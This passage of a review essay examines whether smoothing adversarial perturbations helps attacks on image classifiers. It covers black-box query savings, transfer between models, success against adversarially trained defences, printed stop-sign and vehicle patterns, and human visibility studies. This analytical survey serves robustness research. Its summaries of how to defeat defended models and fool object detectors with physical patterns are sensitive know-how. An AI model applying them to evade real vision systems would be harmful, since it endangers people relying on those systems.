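The blur figures are for whichever tested network was most robust. Dabouei and colleagues plotted length against blur only for ImageNet, where more blur meant longer perturbations. In the text, they report an increase of 1.8 times for all three datasets at $\sigma = 2$. This matches the ImageNet average but not their CIFAR-10 results, where the increase is about eightfold. The CIFAR-10 increase may be larger partly because a blur of 2 pixels removes relatively more from an image 32 pixels wide than from one 224 pixels wide. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST images are smaller still and their increase is modest.

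MNIST is also the dataset where the success rate drops soonest as blur increases. Nearly every pixel in a handwritten digit is fully black or fully white, so a smooth change that covers both a stroke and its background soon pushes one of them out of range. On CIFAR-10, half the attacks still succeed at a blur of 32.8 pixels, about the width of the image. The perturbation is then nearly a uniform tint in each colour channel. At $\sigma = 100$, the success rate on one network was 52 per cent for birds but 6.5 per cent for cars, perhaps because that network relies on overall colour more for some classes than for others.

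These success rates were measured without a norm budget. *SmoothFool* can make the perturbation as large as the pixel range allows, so the results show that very smooth perturbations exist but give little indication of how many would fit within, say, 8 levels. The lengths in the last column are a better guide to how much smoothing weakens the attack. At a fixed budget, an attack fails on the images that need a smooth perturbation longer than the budget allows. When the budget is large, smoothing may cause no failures. On ImageNet, with the largest pixel change set to 16 levels, blurs of 5 and 10 pixels left the success rate on the source model at 100 per cent.

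To compare with *SmoothFool*, Dabouei and colleagues built a penalty-based attack by replacing the TV term of an older method with the squared high-frequency content of the perturbation. This attack did worse than *SmoothFool* on every dataset. On ImageNet, it fooled five networks on 58 to 66 per cent of images, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for *SmoothFool*, and its perturbations were longer and rougher. High frequencies made up 29 to 39 per cent of their squared length, compared with 3.5 to 5.1 per cent for *SmoothFool* and 66 to 87 per cent for DeepFool.

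This is weak evidence against penalties in general. The penalised attack used one fixed weight per dataset, which Dabouei and colleagues chose for maximum smoothness, and had no term for the size of the perturbation. It also kept increasing the cross-entropy after the label had changed. Searching for the weight separately for each image and using a margin loss would probably have narrowed the gap.

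### Searching without gradients

In a black-box attack, the attacker can send images to the model and see its outputs but can't compute gradients. They can estimate the gradient by measuring how the loss changes along random directions. In $d$ dimensions, $q$ random orthogonal directions capture on average $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/d}$. With 200 directions and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.04.

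Suppose the attacker draws directions only from low-frequency patterns. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies both horizontally and vertically leaves a sixty-fourth of the dimensions, or 2,352. If a subspace of $k$ dimensions holds a share $\rho$ of the gradient's squared length, the cosine becomes about

$$\sqrt{\rho\,\frac{q}{k}}$$

and the restriction helps whenever $\rho$ is larger than $k/d$. For example, if the low frequencies hold 30 per cent of the squared length, 200 directions give a cosine of 0.16. An unrestricted search would need about 3,800 directions to match that.

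The restricted search's cosine with the gradient can never exceed $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, however many directions the attacker tries. An attacker with enough queries should therefore eventually lift the restriction, and an attacker who has the gradient has no reason to impose it. When queries are limited, the restriction helps if the low frequencies hold a larger share of the gradient's squared norm than of the dimensions, even if that share is less than half.

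In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted existing black-box attacks to low-frequency cosine patterns, which cut the number of queries needed by a factor of 2 to 4. The restricted attacks also got past defences that transform an image before classifying it, even when the attacker knew neither the model nor the defence.

Recent work has moved to attackers who see only the model's top label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, calculate how many random patterns of pluses and minuses such an attacker would have to try on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, for an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. Under the most favourable constant, their formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$. (They print it as $1.5^{13}$, apparently a slip.)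 But a partial match is enough. In earlier experiments they cite, having the correct signs for the top 20 to 30 per cent of gradient entries gave success rates above 70 per cent.

RayS, an older attack of this type, starts from a constant shift, the smoothest pattern. It then flips the sign of halves of the pattern, then quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps a flip only if it brings the decision boundary closer. After 510 flips on a colour image 224 pixels wide, the smallest blocks still hold 588 values each. A perturbation that RayS finds with few queries is therefore coarse, although its objective has no smoothness term.

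Equal blocks have a weakness, which Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation. If 300 values in a block should be positive and 288 negative, and all affect the loss equally, flipping the whole block changes the loss only as much as flipping 12 values would. Their attack, DPAttack, splits the image along the pattern of its starting direction, so that values likely to share a sign stay together.

The starting direction also requires no queries. DPAttack generates it from a random mix of frequencies, in proportions that depend on the clean image and on models' sensitivity to each frequency band. Liu and colleagues report that this start is closer to the decision boundary than a random one and better aligned with the signs of the gradient. They also report higher success rates than earlier hard-label attacks, particularly with few queries. Most photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so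 the start will usually be fairly coarse, though it doesn't have to be. This suggests that an attacker can shrink the search with a more flexible method than the fixed low-frequency cut-off of 2018.

### Transfer to another model

A calculation shows how smoothing could weaken an attack on one model and strengthen it on another. Suppose the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model whose gradient has a smooth part and a rough part, each of length $a$. The target model's gradient has the same smooth part, but its rough part is unrelated to the source's. A step of length 1 along the source's full gradient gains $\sqrt{2}\,a = 1.41a$ on the source but only $0.71a$ on the target. If the attacker first removes the rough part, the step gains $a$ on both, which is 29 per cent less than before on the source and 41 per cent more on the target.

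The result depends entirely on the assumption that models respond more similarly to coarse patterns than to fine ones. If they responded more similarly to fine patterns, smoothing would hurt transfer as well.

Dabouei and colleagues tested transfer between three ImageNet networks with six smoothing filters. Smoothing raised the transfer rate in all 24 comparisons. For example, the rate from VGG16 to ResNet-101 rose from 12.6 per cent without smoothing to 20.7 per cent with a Gaussian blur of 10 pixels. The filter's width mattered more than its shape.

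Some of the improvement in transfer after blurring may come from larger perturbations. Each perturbation was rescaled so that its largest pixel change was 16 levels. An unblurred DeepFool perturbation follows the gradient, which typically has a few high peaks, so most of its pixels change very little after rescaling. Blurring flattens the peaks, so the same rescaling leaves a perturbation with a greater Euclidean length. A comparison with sign-based attacks would avoid this problem, because they use nearly the full budget at every pixel with or without smoothing.

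They also computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that must work on many images. A blur of 10 pixels raised the success rate on the source network, VGG16, from 78.3 to 84.5 per cent at the same budget. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because the algorithm builds the pattern image by image without finding the best one, and because the pattern must also work on images that weren't used to compute it. Too much smoothing can also reduce transfer, which peaked at a blur of 5 pixels on three of the four other networks and fell slightly at 10.

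In a cleaner test, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, attacked six networks using overhead photographs of ships and aircraft and a budget of 16 levels, then removed only the smoothing term. This term, which differs from total variation, averages the perturbation over a small sliding window and sums the absolute values of the averages. The attack, as they write it, rewards a high sum. Within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a window's average is largest in absolute value when all its pixels change in the same direction, so the reward favours smooth patterns.

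| Source model | Target model | Without smoothing term | With smoothing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | VGG-16 | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | VGG-19 | 18.6% | 24.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 60.5% | 69.9% |

On the ship images, the term raised success rates by 6 to 10 points where transfer was difficult and by almost nothing where the attack already worked on nearly every image.

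Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the smoothing term, using the aircraft images with ResNet-34 as the source. The attack's success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 47 per cent with no smoothing to 75 per cent at a weight of 400. On the other five networks, it stayed above 90 per cent up to a weight of 200 and then began to fall. They chose 200 as a compromise. The best amount of smoothing therefore depends on the target network, which a black-box attacker knows little about.

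Liu and colleagues' comparison with older attacks includes a counterexample. The translation-invariant attack of Dong and colleagues blurs the gradient at every step, which also smooths the perturbation. On the aircraft images, again with ResNet-34 as the source, it did better than plain PGD on ResNet-50 (19.6 against 12.3 per cent) and DenseNet-121 (16.3 against 9.3). But it did worse on VGG-16 (3.1 against 4.1) and on Inception-ResNet-v2 (2.7 against 7.4), the network on which the smoothing term had helped most. Liu and colleagues took these figures from an earlier study and don't discuss the reversal. The two attacks may differ in more than the blur, so this is weaker evidence than the ablation, but it is a reason to doubt that every way of smoothing improves transfer.

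### Defended models

Dabouei and colleagues report much larger gains against defences. They tested six defences on a CIFAR-10 network, using perturbations computed without knowledge of the defence. Against adversarial training with PGD, an unsmoothed iterative sign attack succeeded on 21.0 per cent of images. *SmoothFool* succeeded on 57.2 per cent with a blur of 1 pixel and 72.8 per cent with a blur of 5. Against a denoiser that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, the sign attack succeeded on 9.3 per cent and the smoothest version of *SmoothFool* on 66.2 per cent.

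These numbers are hard to interpret because the perturbations differed in size as well as smoothness. At a blur of 2 pixels, the average *SmoothFool* perturbation on CIFAR-10 had a Euclidean length of 1.60, equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values by about 7 levels. Since real perturbations aren't spread evenly, many probably peaked above 8 levels, the limit Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training on these images. A network trained this way may have failed because the perturbation was larger than any it had trained on. DeepFool is also a poor baseline because its perturbations barely cross the undefended model's decision boundary, so there is little reason to expect them to work on another model.

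One of their defences was to train a network on *SmoothFool* perturbations with a blur of 1 pixel. Perturbations with that blur then succeeded on only 11.5 per cent of images, but those with a blur of 5 pixels succeeded on 53.4 per cent. Training on finer perturbations seems to protect poorly against coarser ones, although here too the coarser perturbations were probably larger.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker avoided the size problem in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) by holding the $\ell_\infty$ budget fixed. They attacked the leading defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet-style photographs. They restricted perturbations to different parts of the frequency range to test whether low-frequency attacks did so well because they excluded high frequencies in particular, or because any restriction to fewer dimensions makes the search easier. Success improved only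 when the low frequencies remained, so the smaller search space alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Their other main finding was that models defended by adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. The defended models had apparently learned to resist the perturbations they saw in training, which were mostly high-frequency. Low-frequency attacks did better than unrestricted ones even when the attacker had full access to the defended model. By the subset argument, this can only happen if the unrestricted attack failed to find the best perturbation within the budget, for example because it ran for too few steps. A low-frequency attack is therefore a useful check on a defence that looks strong against ordinary PGD. The defences tested were from 2017, so we would need a new test to know whether the finding holds for current ones.

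### Printed patterns

The printer, the air and the camera each blur a printed perturbation before it reaches the model. As distance increases, the pattern covers fewer camera pixels, so each pixel averages more of it. If a pattern 400 cells wide spans 100 pixels, each pixel averages a block of 4 by 4 cells, even with a perfect lens. A checkerboard of single cells then averages out completely, while a wave that repeats every 8 cells keeps 65 per cent of its amplitude and one that repeats every 32 cells keeps 98 per cent.

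At twice the distance, each pixel averages 8 by 8 cells. The 8-cell wave now disappears too, while the 32-cell wave keeps 90 per cent of its height. Patterns somewhat too fine for the sensor can also show up as false coarse ones (aliasing), so the model may receive a pattern quite different from the one the attacker computed.

A smoothness penalty therefore removes detail that the camera would have removed anyway. Its main drawback, a larger perturbation, also matters less in physical attacks. Wei and colleagues point out that these attacks already need strong perturbations so that a sensor can detect them, and that the perturbations are usually visible. In digital attacks, by contrast, the perturbation has to stay small, and fine detail reaches the model intact.

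In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif and colleagues (2016) misled face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. They added a TV term because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a perturbation that relies on those differences may not survive being photographed. Dabouei and colleagues cite this work as showing that smoothness makes perturbations more effective in the real world. The physical reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the TV term changes success rates.

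*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) comes closest to a direct comparison. Eykholt and colleagues first limited the perturbation with an $\ell_p$ norm, which produced very pixelated patterns. The pixelation lowered the attack's success rate, especially as the viewer moved away from the sign. When they replaced the norm with total variation, the patterns became smoother and the attack worked from further away.

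They give no figures for this comparison, only for the finished attack on stop signs. The detector missed a sign covered by an adversarial poster in 85.6 per cent of video frames indoors and 72.5 per cent outdoors, starting from a distance of 30 feet. But the finished attack also used a new loss function and simulated changes in the sign's position and rotation, so we can't tell how much of its success came from TV. Even with smoothing, the attack failed at long range, in poor light or from sharp angles, because the camera lost the details of the perturbation.

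Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument with more elaborate simulations in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*. They compute patterns for the whole surface of a vehicle and include isotropic TV in the objective. They write that changes in distance and viewpoint cause aliasing and loss of information in fine textures, which can make an attack fail completely.

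They also describe how TV can weaken an attack. In each training step, the model's input shows only one side of the vehicle, so only the visible surface receives a gradient from the attack loss. The TV penalty acts on the entire surface. On the hidden side, no attack gradient opposes the penalty, so it gradually smooths away patterns from earlier steps. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude the hidden surface from each update. This problem wouldn't arise for a flat image, where every pixel gets both gradients at every step.

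Simulation makes the separate contribution of TV harder to judge. If the attacker already averages the loss over realistic distances and camera blur, very fine detail has almost no effect on that loss, so the optimiser tends neither to add such detail nor to remove what was in the random starting pattern. A small TV weight would remove it, and the success rate might hardly change. If the simulation leaves out distance or blur, TV takes their place and could matter a great deal. A fair test would vary only the TV weight, keep the simulation and perturbation size fixed, and measure success at several distances. The 2025 ablation on ships and aircraft comes closest to this design, but it was entirely digital and used a different smoothness term.

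### The evidence by setting

| Setting | Effect of smoothing on success | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, fixed budget | Can't improve the best attack; the loss may be too small to notice when the budget is large | Strong: follows from the mathematics |
| Known model, no size limit | None up to a blur of 4 to 19 pixels, then a decline | Good: *SmoothFool* on three datasets |
| Black-box search | Two to four times fewer queries | Good: Guo, Frank and Weinberger, with related gains in Liu and colleagues' DPAttack |
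| Transfer to another standard model | Usually higher, by up to 10 points on ships and 28 on aircraft; little change where transfer is already easy | Moderate: Liu and colleagues isolate the term, but gradient blurring gives mixed results |
| Older defended models | Much higher | Good for Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, who fixed the budget; weak for *SmoothFool*, where size also varied |
| Printed patterns | Probably higher, mainly at a distance | Weak to moderate: sound physical reasons, and early experiments without figures in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* |
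| Patterns on a three-dimensional surface | Can erase useful patterns on the hidden side during training | Weak: a mechanism that Liu and colleagues describe for vehicles |

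## Are smooth perturbations harder to see?

A smooth perturbation can be harder or easier to see than a rough one of the same size, depending on how coarse the pattern looks from the viewer's position and which parts of the photograph it covers.

### Contrast sensitivity and viewing distance

Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast at which people can detect a striped pattern on a plain background. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, fitted a single model of it to data from 18 studies. Sensitivity depends on the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. According to *Beauty and the beholder*, it peaks on average near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. It drops sharply at higher frequencies and more gently at lower ones.

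The frequency of a perturbation in cycles per degree depends on viewing distance. On a screen with 96 pixels per inch, one degree covers about 40 pixels from 60 centimetres away and about 158 pixels from 2.4 metres.

| Pattern | Cycles per degree at 30 cm | At 60 cm | At 2.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel stripes | 10 | 20 | 79 |
| Wave of period 8 pixels | 2.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Wave of period 32 pixels | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5 |

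If an attacker replaces one-pixel stripes with an 8-pixel wave of equal contrast, a viewer 60 centimetres away will probably see the pattern more easily, because its spatial frequency is now close to the peak of the eye's contrast sensitivity. From 2.4 metres, the one-pixel stripes disappear because they exceed the eye's limit of about 60 cycles per degree, and a 32-pixel wave is near the peak. Enlarging the image on the screen has the same effect as moving closer.

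The drop in sensitivity at low frequencies applies to changes in brightness. Ashraf and colleagues note that sensitivity to patterns that vary only in colour stays high at low frequencies, so smoothness doesn't hide a broad tint. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) says that attacks that shift hue and saturation produce unrealistic images that are easy to notice, but it also describes the multicoloured noise from norm-limited attacks as obvious.

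### Texture hides noise and flat areas expose it

A photograph is rarely a plain background, and its own texture can hide added noise. This is called masking. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* estimates the smallest visible change at each pixel, and its masking term is

$$0.115 \times \frac{16\,c^{2.4}}{c^2 + 26^2}$$

where $c$ is the contrast of the surrounding area. The term is about 0.1 at a contrast of 5 and about 6.9 at a contrast of 50, so noise that would stand out in a clear sky may be invisible in grass.

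Strong contrast doesn't always hide a change. *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* treats clear edges, such as the outlines of objects, separately from texture because people look at edges first and know what they should look like. The scale of the texture also matters. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* describes how a patch of noise appears fainter on a background of similar noise. Fine grass should therefore hide fine grain better than it hides a broad blotch.

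A uniform TV penalty doesn't account for any of this, because it penalizes a difference between two neighbouring pixels equally in the sky and in the grass. In the sky, it removes grain that people would have seen, but often leaves a flat patch with a sharp border and no surrounding texture to hide the border. In the grass, it removes grain that the texture would have hidden, and the attacker has to compensate with larger or stronger patches. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's low-frequency perturbations, which were very effective against defended models, were also easy for people to see.

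### Smoothing that follows the photograph

Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem with the filter mentioned earlier, which smooths the perturbation most where the photograph is smooth. The perturbation can still be noisy in textured areas and change abruptly at edges.

They treat the pixels as points in a graph, in which each pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$ has a weight

$$w_{ij} = k_f(x_i, x_j)\,k_s(p_i, p_j).$$

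The first factor is large when the two pixels have similar colours in the original photograph. The second depends on their positions and is zero unless they are close together. Two neighbouring sky pixels therefore have a large weight, and a sky pixel next to a roof pixel has a small one.

Given any pattern $z$, the smoothing step finds the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left\|\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{\delta_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|\delta - z\|^2$$

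where $d_i$ is the sum of the weights at pixel $i$. The first term makes $\delta$ similar at pixels with a large weight between them, and the second keeps it close to $z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = (1-\alpha)\,(I - \alpha \mathcal{W})^{-1} z$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ holds the weights $w_{ij}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Zhang and colleagues then divide each pixel by the filter's output for a constant pattern, so that a constant passes through unchanged.

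Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 100, 100, 200 and 200, and the weights are 1 within each equal pair and 0 across the edge. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the filter changes the pattern $(4, 0, -3, 1)$ to about $(2.05, 1.95, -1.05, -0.95)$. It almost averages each pair but keeps the jump in the middle, where the photograph also has one.

On a perfectly flat photograph with four neighbours per pixel, and away from the borders, this is the same low-pass filter that a quadratic penalty produces, with $\lambda = \alpha/(4(1-\alpha))$. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.997$ for ImageNet photographs, which gives $\lambda \approx 83$, so the filter smooths flat areas very strongly.

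### Inside the Carlini–Wagner attack

The smoothed attack searches over $z$, starting from $z = 0$. At each step, it smooths $z$ to get $\delta$, adds $\delta$ to the photograph and clips the result to the valid range. It then passes the gradient back through the filter, which also smooths the gradient, and updates $z$. The margin loss, the length penalty and the search over weights are the same as in the original attack.

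For large photographs, the smoothing requires an iterative solver. On Inception-v3 the attack took 205 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds without smoothing.

Zhang and colleagues call this a smoothness constraint, but for any $\alpha$ below 1 the filter is invertible. It shrinks rough patterns without eliminating them, so a large enough $z$ can produce any perturbation. The penalty applies to the length of $\delta$, not $z$, so the smoothed and unsmoothed problems have the same best solution. The smoothness must come from the path the search takes from $z = 0$ and its limited number of steps.

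They compared this attack with the original and also tried a simpler approach that smooths the gradient at each step of PGD. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Small MNIST network | Inception-v3, ImageNet | ResNet-v2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
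| PGD with smoothed gradient | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Smoothed Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

On both ImageNet networks, smoothing shortened the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by 39 per cent with almost no change in success. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbations can be made smooth without making them longer or less successful. But the unsmoothed Carlini–Wagner perturbations were clearly far from the shortest possible, because plain PGD, the best attack in the table, found much shorter ones. The result shows that smoothing can help a particular optimiser, perhaps because of how that optimiser handles the length penalty, but the smoothed perturbations were still about two thirds longer than PGD's.

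They estimated visibility with a formula called most apparent distortion (MAD), because it had agreed best with a panel of viewers in an earlier comparison of 15 such measures. The smoothed attack had a lower, and therefore better, score than the original on 93 per cent of ImageNet images. In most of the exceptions, both attacks scored so low that their changes were probably invisible.

The smoothed perturbations were also much shorter, which could explain much of this improvement. At least one example suggests that shape matters too, because the smoothed perturbation was longer than the unsmoothed one but had a better MAD score. It also stayed invisible when Zhang and colleagues magnified local variation in the image, which exposed the patterns left by the other attacks. They didn't run their own trial with viewers.

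### Where image-shaped smoothing fails

The attack needed one of its largest ImageNet perturbations for a photograph with flat stripes. Pixels along a stripe have nearly the same colour, so the weights between them are large and the perturbation must be almost constant along the stripe. Zhang and colleagues explain that this leaves few independent ways to change the image. MNIST digits cause a similar problem for PGD with a smoothed gradient, because in their large black and white areas the smoothed gradient has little in common with the original.

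Smoothing also made the attack less successful against some defended networks. On an Inception-v3 adversarially trained with single-step attacks, it lowered the Carlini–Wagner success rate from 95 to 75 per cent, although on MNIST it raised the rate from 93 to 99 per cent. When the defender filtered images before classification without the attacker's knowledge, smoothing lowered the success rate from 82 to 68 per cent. However, the smoothed perturbations were shorter in that test, and among perturbations no longer than 5, the smoothed attack succeeded more often, at 67 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

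### Do pixel norms match what people notice?

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used ten perturbations for each photograph, two of them from real attacks. Participants strengthened a perturbation one key press at a time, could step back to the original, and stopped when they first noticed a difference. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all the attention checks.

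In one comparison, two perturbations of the cat each changed 288 red values by the same amount. The median participant needed a change of 62 levels to notice the perturbation when the changed pixels were scattered at random, but only 37 when they were around the eyes. At equal strength, the two perturbations have the same size in every $\ell_p$ norm, so no choice of $p$ can account for the difference.

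Another pair of perturbations bears more directly on smoothness. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the same amount, in a noisy pattern. Sen and colleagues also built a perturbation that moved every value by the same amount towards the middle of the brightness range. At the same strength, the two are nearly equal in every norm. Their figures for the panda image imply that the median participant noticed the noisy perturbation at about 4 levels but the other only at 9.5.

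The second pattern changes direction only where the photograph crosses the middle of the range, so it resembles the image-shaped perturbations of Zhang and colleagues. This is fairly good evidence that a perturbation's shape can make it harder to notice. However, the pattern wasn't designed to fool a model, and a gradual loss of contrast may be especially hard to notice when it happens one key press at a time.

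When Sen and colleagues limited the same change to a central square, people noticed it at 6 levels, even though the square covered only 11 per cent of the panda image. The researchers suspect that the square's border made the change noticeable. A TV penalty can leave similar borders.

Of the measures the study tested, the $\ell_3$ norm varied least across the images that people had marked as just noticeably different. That is a weak reason to adopt it, since the study used only three photographs and mostly artificial perturbations, and the norm still varied a lot.

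### SSIM and learned distances

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two images, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Unlike a norm, it partly accounts for masking. With the usual constants, random noise of 8 levels lowers the score to about 0.51 in a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 2 levels, but only to 0.98 in a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 40.

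Brightening a mid-grey window evenly by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998. A blotch much larger than the window therefore lowers SSIM mainly at its border, so SSIM is lenient on smooth perturbations. It also doesn't account for viewing distance unless the researcher resizes the image first. Sen and colleagues found that people's thresholds didn't fall at a constant SSIM.

Sen and colleagues also tried the distance between Inception-v3's internal activations for the two images. For the macaw image, the median distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots but 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. This was a hard test for a learned distance, because the PGD perturbation was computed to change the output of that same network. LPIPS has weights fitted to human judgements and may do better, especially when its network differs from the one under attack, but they didn't test it.

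### A low-frequency attack tested on people

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) produces smooth perturbations using the encoder and decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses a photograph into a short code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Small changes to the code tend to produce coarse changes in the image. The attack changes the code to raise a classifier's loss, averaged over random resizing and cropping, and blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

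They computed the Fourier spectrum of the perturbations for 100 images. The perturbations weakened more steeply towards high frequencies than those from any other attack they compared. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the attack's average success rate over nine networks, including the source, was 89.9 per cent, compared with 83.4 per cent for the best older attack. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it was 71.3 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent.

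In the user study, eight people viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. The table below combines the participants' answers with the image measurements for attacks computed on ResNet-50. The typical pixel change is converted from the average signal-to-noise ratio that Shaar and colleagues report.

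| Images | Judged original | Typical pixel change, in levels | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 17 | 0.757 | 0.124 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 13 | 0.718 | 0.323 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 20 | 0.742 | 0.235 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 12 | 0.765 | 0.232 |

People spotted the smooth perturbations about as often as those of GI-FGSM, which works directly on pixels. If every participant judged every image, the two differ by a single answer. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, was much harder to spot. An undetectable attack would score the same as clean images, 91.5 per cent, not the 50 per cent chance level that Shaar and colleagues use for comparison. Even DiffAttack scored far below 91.5 per cent.

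The effect of smoothness is hard to isolate because the perturbations differed in size. The nominal budget was 16 levels, but it was only a soft penalty, and the typical change was 20 levels. Varying the budget between 4 and 32 levels also barely changed the attack's success. The larger perturbations may have helped the attack transfer and been easier to see. Smoothness might have partly offset the added visibility, since GI-FGSM's smaller perturbations were just as easy to spot.

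P2FA had the smallest pixel change and the highest SSIM of the four attacks, yet people spotted it most often. LPIPS correctly ranked DiffAttack as the hardest to see, but it also ranked P2FA as slightly harder to see than the latent attack and much harder to see than GI-FGSM, although people spotted both of those less often. With eight participants and four attacks, this is only a rough test of the measures, and Shaar and colleagues describe their user study as a directional signal.

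They also removed the blurring step from the attack. Average success rose from 89.9 to 98.2 per cent, but the images were less similar to the originals, with LPIPS worsening from 0.235 to 0.381. Blurring reduced the typical pixel change from about 26 to 20 levels, so part of its improvement to LPIPS came from a smaller perturbation.

### Noticing a change and naming the object

Sen and colleagues tested when an image first looks different from an original the viewer has just seen, whereas Shaar and colleagues tested whether an image looks modified to a viewer without an original to compare it with. A grey cast over a photograph might be obvious in the first test but be mistaken for the effect of dull weather in the second.

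Unlike these two studies, an earlier experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter asked people what the images showed, using small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As Sen and colleagues describe it, people could assign two perturbed versions of an image to different categories even when both were the same distance from the original in a pixel norm. So such a norm is also an unreliable guide to whether the correct label has stayed the same.

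People usually notice a change well before it alters what they think the object is. A blotchy photograph of a panda still shows a panda, so a model that labels it a gibbon is wrong even if the blotches are obvious. Visible blotches do matter to an attacker who has to get past a human inspector.

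## Does smoothing make a perturbation look like something?

Smoothing alone doesn't make a perturbation look like something. Blurred random noise has a low TV, but people see only blotches in it. People easily recognise a pen drawing of a cat, even though it has many abrupt jumps between black and white. Smoothness depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, while recognising an object depends on how parts of an image fit together over much larger distances. Perceptual coherence, the degree to which people see an organised pattern or object in a perturbation, therefore needs separate evidence.

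People easily confuse the two because researchers have long used smoothness penalties to get recognisable images out of neural networks.

### Total variation as a prior on natural images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph survives in a network's internal activations. They recorded the activations $\Phi_0$ for a photograph, started from random noise and searched for an image $x$ that produced similar ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, they minimised

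$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_6^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

The second term keeps pixel values within a normal range. The third is isotropic TV when $\beta = 1$, applied to the whole image because there is no original to perturb.

Without the last two terms, the search could end at a noisy image that matches the activations but looks nothing like the photograph. The penalties act as a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible, made before seeing the activations. A TV penalty gives each image a prior probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)}$, so the most probable image is a blank one. The prior contains no information about objects such as cats or buildings.

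With $\beta = 1$, the reconstructions had isolated spikes. The network samples only some positions as it shrinks its internal maps, and the TV penalty is small for sharp changes confined to those positions. A cone-shaped bump of height $h$ and radius $R$ has a TV of $\pi h R$, so a narrower bump has a smaller penalty. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is $\pi h^2$ at any radius. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

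*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) extended the method to activation maximisation, the search for an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. But according to *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), reconstructions made with this prior from AlexNet's late, fully connected layers don't look much like natural images. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) calls TV a weak but relatively unbiased prior.

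Later work on feature visualisation, which means making images that excite parts of a network, often penalised high frequencies directly or blurred the image between steps. This suppresses noise but also blurs real edges.

### The model, the prior or both

Suppose an attack uses a total variation (TV) penalty and the result looks like a volcano. The volcano can't have come from the penalty, because TV favours flat areas of any shape. The penalty can only have steered the search towards one of the smoother images that the model labels as a volcano. A stronger prior could add much more. For example, an image generator trained on photographs might draw a convincing mountain even if the model responds only to a patch of orange.

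Expectation may also contribute, since people see a volcano in a blotchy image more easily after being told it is there.

An experiment can separate these sources by changing either the model or the prior while keeping the other fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly, but several come close.

### Optimising at every resolution at once

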